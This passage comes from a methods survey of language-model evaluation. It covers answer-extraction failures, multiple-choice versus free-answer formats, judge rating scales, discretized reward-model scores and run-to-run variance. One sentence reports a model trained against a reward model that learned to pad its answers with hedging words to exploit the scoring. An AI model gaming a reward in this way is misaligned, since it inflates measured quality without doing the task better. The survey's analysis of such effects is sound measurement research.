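The researchers could correct only the first of these scores from the stored text. When they accepted any reply that began with the reference answer, the score rose by almost 80 points. Qwen3.6's replies contained no answers to extract. GPT-5.4's 0.3% came from the service's error messages, which the extraction program had read as answers, and some of the letters in them happened to be right. If no extraction rule raises a low score, the evaluator has to check whether the stored replies contain answers.

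Readable answers can also be ambiguous. In one task, models had to rate the severity of a software vulnerability with a standard code. The prompt told them to put the code on the last line, but the released scoring program took the last code anywhere in the reply. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same replies. Among cases where at least one rule found a code, the two disagreed 30.4% of the time overall and 96.5% of the time for the model Primus-Merged.

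### Gains that come from easier extraction

A new prompt or training method can raise a score by making the answers easier to extract. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) studied whether models become cheaper to run when told to answer in clipped language without articles or prepositions. With this instruction, Gemma-4-E4B's measured accuracy on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU rose from 36.5% to 71.9%, but the share of replies in which the scoring program could find an answer also rose, from 49% to 88%.

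Dividing accuracy by that share gives the accuracy on readable replies, which rose from about 74% to about 82%. This 8-point rise is only a rough estimate of the improvement, because the two runs produced readable replies to different sets of questions. Still, most of the apparent 35-point gain probably came from extraction. Some of the full-sentence replies may also have reached the 400-token limit before giving an answer, and no extraction rule could have recovered those.

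Adeyemi and colleagues claimed a gain for clipped answers over normal ones only where the program had found an answer in at least 95% of the normal replies. Of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and test condition, 45 fell below that threshold. The threshold helps avoid crediting clipping with gains that arose only because the program found no answer in some normal replies, but it also excludes cases where part of the gain may be real. If the replies are complete, re-scoring both sets with a better extraction rule would keep those cases.

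Training could create the same false gain. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and the program can read 70% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, so it scores 42%. Training then raises the share of problems it solves to 62% and the share of readable answers to 98%, which raises the score to 60.8%. The developer would report a gain of almost 19 points, although the share of problems solved rose by only 2 points. The retrained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B in the previous section show how much format can matter after training, since the copies that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.

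### What to do with an unreadable answer

Evaluators who can't read every answer have four main options. Let N be the number of items, R the number of readable answers and C the number of those that are correct. On multiple-choice questions, c is the chance of guessing right. If a judge examines the unreadable replies, J is the number it accepts as correct. The score is then

- C/N if unreadable answers count as wrong
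- C/R if the evaluator excludes them
- (C + c(N − R))/N if each gets the credit expected from a random guess
- (C + J)/N if a judge marks them

The choice of extraction rule can decide which model scores higher. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions. All of model A's answers are readable, and 70 are correct. Model B gives 80 readable answers, of which 64 are correct, and a judge accepts 10 of the other 20 as correct. Model B scores 64, below model A, if unreadable answers count as wrong, and 74, above model A, if the judge's decisions count.

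| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70% | 64% | A |
| Exclude | 70% | 80% | B |
| Credit a random guess | 70% | 69% | A |
| Ask a judge | 70% | 74% | B |

Model B's true score must lie between 64%, if all 20 unreadable answers are wrong, and 84%, if they are all right. Model A's 70% falls inside that range, so we can't tell which model did better without reading the replies. More generally, if A's lead with unreadable answers counted as wrong is larger than B's share of unreadable answers, none of the four treatments can put B ahead. A reader can check this quickly from the two scores and two failure rates.

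Excluding unreadable answers assumes that they would have been right as often as the readable ones, which is unlikely if a model tends to ramble or run out of space on hard questions. Excluding them also rewards a model for answering only when it is confident. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers, so it scored 100.0% if the unreadable ones were excluded and 0.2% if they were counted as wrong. It scored 70.9% on the same task with a new prompt, new settings and a judge.

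When a task is scored by the size of the error, an evaluator who keeps unreadable answers also has to decide how large an error to assign them. One benchmark in the audit excluded unreadable severity codes. When the researchers assigned them the largest possible error instead, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to zero, and the median drop across the affected models was 55.9 points.

Giving an unreadable answer credit for a random guess makes sense only when every question has a known set of options. With this credit, a random letter scores no better on average than nonsense. The evaluator should add the expected credit instead of drawing actual guesses. With 20 four-option questions to fill in, actual guesses would typically move model B's score up or down by about 2 points, enough to reverse model A's one-point lead.

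A judge model can read answers in almost any format, but it also makes mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested JudgeLM-33B, a model built for grading, on GSM8K answers. It agreed with their labels 44.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the conventional program. Their own much smaller grader, with 210 million parameters, reached 98.8%. The same model labelled both its training data and the test answers, so any habitual errors in those labels would raise its score.

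It costs less to use fixed patterns first and a language model only as a backup. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice and numerical answers, and used a language model alone to grade free-form ones. They extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. They then checked 1,280 items from the lowest-scoring runs by hand and agreed with the program on 98.7%. For most of the tests, they checked only items that the program had marked wrong or unreadable. This was a sensible way to find correct answers the program had missed, but it would not catch wrong answers it had accepted.

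The judge's verdict can also be unreadable. Counting it as a wrong answer would penalize the model for the evaluator's failure. Arora and colleagues treat such a verdict as an error instead of a zero, and their software excludes unscored results from the average and reports how many there were. Berriche and colleagues also exclude failed calls to the judge, but they count a model's own unreadable answers as wrong.

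### Whether following a format is part of the ability

Before Hugging Face adopted Math-Verify, its leaderboard team had defended the old scores. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a user of the site, SandInTheDunes, asked why Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so much worse in mathematics than the version without instruction training. The team replied that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that the leaderboard penalized this on purpose. The user objected that a good answer is what matters to people in practice, even if its format is not exact. The team answered that people also need a model to copy the format of their examples, for instance when it writes data. It added that a low score exposes models trained so heavily on one format that they can't use another.

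A program that reads a number from a fixed position can't use a correct answer that appears somewhere else, while a student reading the solution would hardly notice. MATH-Hard combined solving problems and following a format in one number and presented it as a mathematics score. A model that solves 90% of problems but follows the format half the time could get the same score as one that solves 45% and always follows it. The first needs a better prompt or a few lines of code to tidy its output, while the second needs to get much better at mathematics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not affect how other abilities are measured. Reporting the share of readable answers beside the score for correct solutions would serve both kinds of user.

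The team's defence also accounts for only some of the lost points. The model that wrote 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 had put its answer in the required sentence, and the old evaluator still read it as 0. A rule about following examples also doesn't explain why {1} ∪ {1, 4} should be treated as different from {1, 4}. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.3 points on multiple-choice tests at the comparison step, after the program had found an answer in the right place. By 2025, Hugging Face itself described the rejection of correct answers as a problem for anyone trying to measure a model's mathematical ability.

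### A repair that hardly changed the ranking

Extraction can fail very often without changing a ranking much. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 models on Korean and English questions, with the same instruction to put the answer in a box. The program failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies, but only 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was worse at following instructions in Korean.

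The researchers then improved the Korean extraction rule and scored all the replies again. Gemma-3-4B's failure rate fell to 1.14%, and one OLMo model's fell from 66.77% to 14.81%. However, another table in the paper lists 43.4% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies as unreadable by either the main rule or a fallback, so it is unclear how much the new rule helped. The researchers also read 160 of the replies that the new rule still couldn't handle. Only two contained a valid answer, so it is reasonable to count the remaining failures as wrong in this case.

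The old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical. For n models without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank)/(n(n² − 1))

If one of the 15 models rises two places and pushes two others down by one, the squared rank changes are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6. With n = 15, n(n² − 1) is 3,360, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/3,360, or about 0.99. The repair would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.99 if it moved a single model slightly, and the paper attributes most of the remaining difference to Gemma-3-4B.

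The re-scoring supports the paper's claim that extraction faults did not cause the differences between its Korean and English rankings. It is weaker evidence about any particular pair of models, since two models with adjacent ranks can still swap places when the correlation is 0.99. The correlation also does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. A model can gain many points and keep its rank if the next model is far enough ahead, so someone deciding whether Gemma-3-4B is good enough at Korean would need its corrected score as well as its rank.

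## Changing the answer format or the rating scale

Evaluators can change the allowed responses without changing the question. A chemistry problem can come with four answer options or none, and an AI judge can rate an essay from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. If the answer format changes, the model has to answer again, but if only the rating scale changes, the judge can rate the existing answers again.

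Changing the answer format or the rating scale can lower every model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Two models swap places only if the leader loses more points than its rival and the difference is larger than its original lead.

### Option text, letters and free answers

"Multiple choice" covers two different procedures. In cloze scoring, the model sees only the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds the text of each option as a continuation. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, gives the formula for an option made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

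score = log p(y₁ given the question) + log p(y₂ given the question and y₁) + …

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so the rule can favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. Dividing by the number of tokens reduces this bias but can also change the answer. Suppose the correct option has two tokens, each with probability 0.3, and a wrong option has one token with probability 0.15. The wrong option has the higher sum, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, which is less than 0.15, but the correct option has the higher average per token.

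In lettered scoring, the prompt labels the options A, B, C and D, and the model chooses a letter. The model must therefore connect its answer to a label, which some small models do badly. Scoring by option text requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used probabilities for open models and had closed models write their answers, so a gap between an open and a closed model on that test may partly reflect the scoring method.

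Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared these methods on eight small models before and after quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. One test had 2,000 items that asked a model to choose a correct answer over a made-up one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the effect of 4-bit compression depended on the scoring rule:

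| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after compression |
|---|---|
| Option text, average per token | +9.8 points |
| Option text, sum over tokens | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letter, options in the original order | −13.6 |
| Letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

Scoring by option text makes the compressed model look better than the original, while scoring by letter makes it look worse. Averaging over both orders of the options roughly halved the loss under lettered scoring, which suggests that much of it came from a bias toward one position. Across the models and tests, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. All eight models had fewer than two billion parameters, so the disagreement may be smaller in leading models.

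*Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that the better format depends on the task. On tasks that ask for the natural continuation of a text, models did much worse when they answered with a letter. Different models tended to do better with the same format on a given task. An unsuitable format may therefore lower most models' scores together, which would distort the scores more than the ranking.

### What the options give away

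Answer options also help a model that can't produce the answer but can rule out some wrong ones. Suppose model A knows the answers to 50 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Model B knows only 44, but rules out e wrong options on each of the other 56 before guessing. B's expected score is 44 + 56/(4 − e).

| Wrong options model B can rule out | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
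| None | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| One | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Two | 62.5% | 72.0% |

With free answers and no lucky guesses, model A would score 50% and model B 44%. On a multiple-choice test, model B draws level if it can rule out one option on each question it can't answer, and leads by almost ten points if it can rule out two. The usual correction for chance assumes blind guessing, so in the second case it would still put model B ahead, by about 63% to 50%. Model B's partial knowledge is real, so its higher score is misleading only if the test is meant to measure how many answers a model can produce.

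The options sometimes contain clues that have nothing to do with the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question to make guessing harder, but a language model wrote many of the additional wrong options, and these seem easier to recognize.

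That experiment shows that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models use them, because the researchers had trained the model specifically to find them. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may rely on the clues less.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems by comparing the results of each scoring method with a rule-based program's marks for the free-form answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.97 for matching by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, 0.72 for a far larger model that judged the answers without a reference,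 and 0.26 for multiple choice.

In 85% of the disagreements, models got the multiple-choice question right but the free answer wrong, as one would expect if choosing an answer is easier than producing it. The figure of 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that the multiple-choice marks were wrong. The result matters most to evaluators who want to know how well a model answers when it isn't given options.

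When a question has several correct answers, matching responses against a single reference answer will mark some correct ones wrong. Many multiple-choice questions are also too vague without their options, so evaluators have to drop or rewrite them. To compare the formats fairly, they then have to use the same remaining questions in both.

### When the format changes the ranking

Most studies of answer formats find that removing the answer options lowers accuracy, but they disagree about whether it changes how models rank. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and had a panel of AI judges vote on whether each free answer matched the reference. For 11 models tested on the same questions in both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. These drops are similar, so accuracy seems to have fallen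 by nearly the same amount across models, though other models may have swapped places.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots the same 150 questions about one day's news, both as multiple choice with five options and as questions with free answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader marked the free answers.

Chandak and colleagues did find that several models changed rank when they replaced multiple choice with answer matching. This doesn't contradict the news study, because whether models change rank depends on how close their scores are and on whether the leader's score drops more than its rivals' scores. The news study tested six chatbots on one kind of question, so it can't establish what happens on other tests.

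In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models answered the same items in multiple-choice and open-answer formats. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, scores in the two formats differed by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and by 32.9 for Opus, an Anthropic model. Because the effect varies so much between models, changing the format could reverse a large lead. But an AI judge marked the open answers while a fixed rule marked the multiple-choice ones, so part of the gap may come from the judge. The samples were also small, with 10 to 70 observations per model in each condition.

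*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute an answer instead of selecting one. The drop varies with the model and with whether the count includes problems with faulty reference answers. The paper treats the gap for the weakest models as an upper limit on the effect of the format.

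Multiple choice can also hide a difference between two versions of a model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models before and after pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computing power to run. On one multiple-choice test, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. To compare formats with different starting scores, the researchers divided each loss in accuracy by the largest loss possible in that format. By this measure, the average loss was 21% with free answers and 5% with multiple choice. Using more similar wrong options hardly changed the multiple-choice result, so easy options don't explain the smaller loss.

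Answer options occasionally make a question harder. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) gave five models the same questions about long recordings, both as multiple choice and with free answers. It set aside partly correct free answers, which were 39% of the cases. Models succeeded only with multiple choice in 19% of all cases and only with free answers in 6%. On one item, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic answer when it was listed alongside the right one.

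Free-answer questions are a better test for a model that will have to write its own answers. But a program that sends customer messages to one of three departments chooses from fixed options in normal use, so removing the options would make its test less realistic.

### Ties and bunching in a judge's ratings

When free-form answers have no reference answer to compare against, a judge usually has to rate them on a scale. A scale from 1 to 5 allows only five ratings, and AI judges often use just two or three of them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the answers in each pair one at a time. Two of the strongest judges gave even the worse answers average ratings between 7 and 8 out of 10.

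The researchers measured the resulting ties on 5,000 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had already chosen the better one. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge rates GPT-4's choice higher. Lenient agreement also counts ties. On the 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B had strict agreement of 50.1% and lenient agreement of 92.6%. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the judge gave both answers the same rating in 42.5% of pairs and put only 7.4% in the wrong order.

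Using ten levels instead of five breaks many ties, but the new distinctions may be wrong. The last column below gives half credit for each tie, the average credit from breaking ties at random.

| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Right, with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
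| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

For Llama, the finer scale added 11.1 points of correct orderings and 4.3 points of wrong ones. InternLM's strict agreement doubled, but its wrong orderings rose just as much, so its extra distinctions were no better than chance. Across the 12 judges, the figure in the last column changed by between −0.9 and +3.4 points when the scale went from five levels to ten. A large rise in strict agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge has become more accurate.

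Girrbach and colleagues recommend using the probabilities behind the rating. Before a judge writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability-weighted rating multiplies each number on the scale by its probability and adds the results:

weighted rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose a judge's most likely rating for each of two answers is 8. For the first answer, the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the weighted rating is 8.2. For the second, they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so it is 7.8. The whole-number ratings would usually tie, while the weighted ratings show a slight preference for the first answer. The weighted ratings also don't vary with the random seed, because they are calculated from the probabilities without sampling a number.

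On ten collections of answer pairs, this method raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 80% and that of Phi-4 from 74% to 80%, compared with ratings from 1 to 10 with ties broken at random. But Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 74% to 64%, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, scored zero because it didn't follow the required prompt. Weighting also barely improved the correlation with existing 1-to-5 ratings, which stayed at 0.59 for Phi-4. The method mainly helps to separate answers that would otherwise tie, and evaluators have to check that it works for their judge.

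### The same answers on thirteen scales

A judge may also give a different opinion of the same answer when the numbers on the scale change. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer the questions in six benchmarks and then rate its own answers on thirteen scales. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 5, and others were odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers converted every rating to a common range with

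100 × (rating − lowest possible)/(highest possible − lowest possible)

If the judge had used all the scales consistently, the converted scores would have matched apart from rounding. Switching from a 0-to-5 to a 0-to-100 scale changed the average by at most 1.3 points on five benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding prompts and relies on the judge's view of overall quality, the average fell by 4.1 points. The 0-to-10 scale lowered the Arena-Hard average by the same amount and changed the other averages by up to 2.2 points. A 0.3-to-0.7 scale lowered the Arena-Hard score by 9.1 points.

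Some of these shifts occur because the judge picks certain numbers more often than others. On the 0-to-5 scale, it gave 78.9% of answers the top rating. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it chose 7.0 most often instead of the maximum, and 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give perfect answers the maximum rating nearly removed the problem on one mathematics benchmark but left much of it on Arena-Hard.

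Kim and colleagues also tested the effect on rankings, with GPT-5-mini judging eight models on six of the scales. The order of the eight was the same on every scale, on both Arena-Hard and the mathematics benchmark. The gaps between models did change, as the Arena-Hard scores of two neighbours in the ranking show:

| Scale | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-3-12B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 2.0 |
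| 0 to 10 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 71.4 | 68.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 60.1 | 58.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 1.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 4.4 |

GPT-4o-mini leads in every row, but comparing scores from different rows can reverse the order. If one laboratory rated GPT-4o-mini from 0 to 10 and another rated Gemma-3-12B from 0 to 5, Gemma would appear to win by 69.3 to 67.2. Both scales are common, and converting the scores to percentages would hide which scale each laboratory used.

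The ranking's stability may depend on the judge. Moving from the 0-to-5 scale to the 0.74-to-1.48 scale changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's ratings by more than ten points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The ranking experiment used only GPT-5-mini, so it can't show whether the ranking would stay the same with a judge as inconsistent as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Which scale agrees best with people

Consistency between scales doesn't show which scale gives the best ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the students' and the judges' average ratings with the intraclass correlation, which is lower when one group rates every item higher by the same amount, as well as when the groups rank the items differently. If people rate three answers 2,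 3 and 4 and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67.

Agreement between the AI judges and human raters was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The first two figures are close, and the best scale varied between benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, it was 0 to 10. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rating of 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100. The comparison is therefore about the numerical range, not the number of levels. The human ratings could also change with the scale, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the AI judges had improved.

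Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied both the number of levels and the range. They combined ten judge models, three prompts and four scales into 120 designs, and used each to rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. People had rated the same sentences from 1 to 7. After the judges' ratings were converted to that range, those from the 0 to 1 (with decimals) and 0 to 100 scales had an average error of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-level scales, 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

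Some of that advantage comes from rounding. The human score for each sentence was an average over 10 or 15 people, so it usually wasn't a whole number. Even if a judge's estimate matched that score exactly, rounding it to one of seven levels would create an average error of about a quarter of a point. Finer scales can therefore have a smaller error even if the judge's estimates before rounding are no better.

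Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on the 1-to-7 range. The −3-to-3 scale caused most of the large shifts, perhaps because judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the toxicity scale. Excluding that scale reduced the average shift between scales from 0.19 to 0.07 points. Longer prompts with examples also reduced the shifts. Replacing the judge model changed whether the average rating was too high or too low in 83% of comparisons, about twice as often as changing the scale or prompt did.

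The design also changed which judge seemed best. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three of the ten models at rating sentiment on the seven-level scales, but came eighth to tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues tested whether the scale also changes the order of the models whose answers a judge rates. Kim and colleagues tested this and found no change.

### The case for coarser scores

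Finer ratings help only if the extra differences reflect quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that these differences often don't. A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually to train another model, and it can give every answer a slightly different score. One of their prompts was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are equally correct answers. One reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

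The paper separates two properties that an ordinary accuracy figure can mix together:

- Discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal quality in which the better answer gets the higher score.
- Oversensitivity is the share of pairs of equal quality in which the two answers get different scores. Specificity is 1 minus this share.

Evaluators can treat scores as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance. A larger tolerance lowers oversensitivity, but it also turns some correct orderings into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a simple case. Answers are either good or bad, the average scores of the two groups are one unit apart, and noise moves each score by up to half a unit in either direction, with every amount equally likely. With a tolerance of t units, between 0 and 1,

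discriminative ability = 1 − t²/2

specificity = t(2 − t)

With no tolerance, good answers always score above bad ones, but two equally good or equally bad answers never tie. The average of the two measures is highest, at 83%, when t = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. Reducing the scores to two values, with a cutoff halfway between the good and bad answers, is more accurate here. It gives 100% on both measures because every good answer falls above the cutoff and every bad one below.

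Real reward models don't come with a known cutoff. The researchers estimated each model's uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network, and then grouped answers whose scores were probably equivalent. On questions with several correct answers, this changed the results for a reward model called GRM as follows:

| Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 41.4% |
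| Grouped by estimated uncertainty | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| Split in two at the median | 66.5% | 59.4% |

Grouping improved the average of the two measures for all four reward models tested, but it lowered the share of questions on which GRM scored every correct answer above every wrong one from 83.3% to 35.3%. The median split did worse than grouping on both measures, probably because the share of good answers to a question isn't necessarily half. A coarse scale with its boundary in the wrong place can discard useful differences between answers and keep useless ones.

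The researchers also trained a language model with the original and the grouped scores. Grouping gave a clear improvement in 10 of 24 comparisons and no clear loss in the others. This supports using coarser scores in training, where a model can learn to exploit small, irrelevant preferences in the scoring. In one experiment, a model trained with a reward model that slightly favoured hedging learned to fill its answers with words such as "possibly". All the training experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and none tested whether grouping gives a better ranking of finished models.

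Whether to score models on a fine or coarse scale depends on what causes the small differences between them. Random differences tend to cancel out over many questions, so a finer scale does little harm, but a judge's preference for one model's style persists. Suppose two models answer every question correctly, but the judge gives the concise one 9 out of 10 and the chatty one 8. Pass-or-fail scoring removes this gap, so it is the better rule if only correctness matters. If the evaluator is comparing essays and the 9s really are better written, pass-or-fail scoring would hide the difference the test was meant to find.

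## Running the same model again

A model's score can change when only the random seed changes. Many published gaps between models come from a single run of each, and repeated runs show how much of a gap could be luck.

### Twenty runs of nine small models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. The models had about 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Two of the tests were very short. AIME 2024, from an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. AMC 2023 has 40, so one answer moves it by 2.5 points.

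The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the upper figure is probably the distance between a high run and a low one. If a model solves item i with probability p_i, the standard deviation of its score between runs is

√(average of p_i(1 − p_i)/N)

The product p_i(1 − p_i) is never more than 0.25, so on 30 items the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if the answers are independent. In the paper's table of ten-run results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 2 and 9 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is large enough that two equally good models, run once each, will differ by more than 13.9 points one time in 20.

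In Microsoft's 2025 report on its Phi-4-reasoning models, one model scored anywhere from 30% to 70% over 50 runs of AIME 2025, another 30-problem test. The highest and lowest of 50 runs are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart. At the maximum standard deviation of 9.1 points, that is 41 points, so chance alone could produce a range this wide. Ranges grow with the number of runs, so a range from 50 runs isn't comparable with one from five.

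Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation of the score by √k. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024 were very unstable with one or two runs and much steadier with ten, and they recommend at least ten runs for small tests. More runs reduce the noise further. In the example above, the 13.9-point threshold falls to 4.4 points with ten runs of each model and to 1.7 with 64, the number DeepSeek used for its own models.

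### Gains within the starting model's own variation

Several research groups trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, further with reinforcement learning and reported better scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models on the same software, running each model ten times on each AIME test. The table gives average scores and standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
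|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but the new runs showed no significant gain. The paper also reports that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's runs. A single run of each model therefore could not have shown that those improvements were real.

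An average of ten runs is much steadier than a single run, so it can still show a real gain. DeepScaleR's lead over the starting model on AIME 2024 is 8.3 points, with a standard error of √(4.8²/10 + 6.6²/10), or 2.6 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept that DeepScaleR is a real improvement. Open-RS2's lead is 2.6 points, which is smaller than its standard error of 2.9.

Lucky seeds are also a doubtful explanation for the original Open-RS claim. Hochlehnert and colleagues list its published score as an average over 32 attempts per problem, which would have removed most of the effect of luck. Different prompts or settings, or an unfairly low score for the starting model, seem more likely.

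Some of these other causes can have large effects. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. When the researchers ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. If each score is an average of ten runs, the default in that part of the study, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five. The hardware probably contributed something, but not necessarily all 8 points. Switching evaluation programs had no effect on one model's score but lowered that of another, s1.1-7B, from 22.2% to 17.7%. Those scores average only three runs, so the drop could still be due to chance.

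### Repeated runs of newer models

The models in those studies are old and mostly small. Measurements from 2026 generally show less variation, although the amount differs greatly between models and tests.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten locally hosted models five times each. The standard deviation of a model's score averaged 1.3 points, and the highest was 2.8, for Gemma 4 26B. The main suite has 28 tasks, so even a short test can give stable scores. Tasks that a model always solves or never solves add nothing to the variation between runs.

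For three of the ten models, the leaderboard score lay outside the range of the five repeats. This is about what chance predicts, so it doesn't suggest that someone picked unusual runs. By chance, the leaderboard run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six runs, so it will be the highest or the lowest a third of the time.

*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, ran every combination of model and test condition three times. The standard deviation varied widely by model, from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The paper pools all 18 combinations into one figure of 0.70 and treats any gap below 1.93 points between two single runs as no difference. Pooling makes sense because three repeats give a very unreliable estimate for any one model. But the noisiest Kimi K3 result supplies about two thirds of the pooled variance, so the common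 threshold is probably too strict for the steady models and too lenient for Kimi K3. If the two extreme figures are accurate, single runs of those two models would have to differ by about 4.9 points to count as different.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when its results on individual tests change. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times with identical settings. The model's overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. These changes largely cancelled out in the total, but they would matter more to a customer whose job resembled one of the 16.

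Agents have more opportunities to vary than models that answer a single question. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which has agents operate business software, traces much of the variation to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. Each choice changes what the agent sees next. The variation was largest on complicated tasks involving several applications. In one example with three runs per agent, Claude Opus and Qwen would have tied if only the best run were reported, because both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce its result.

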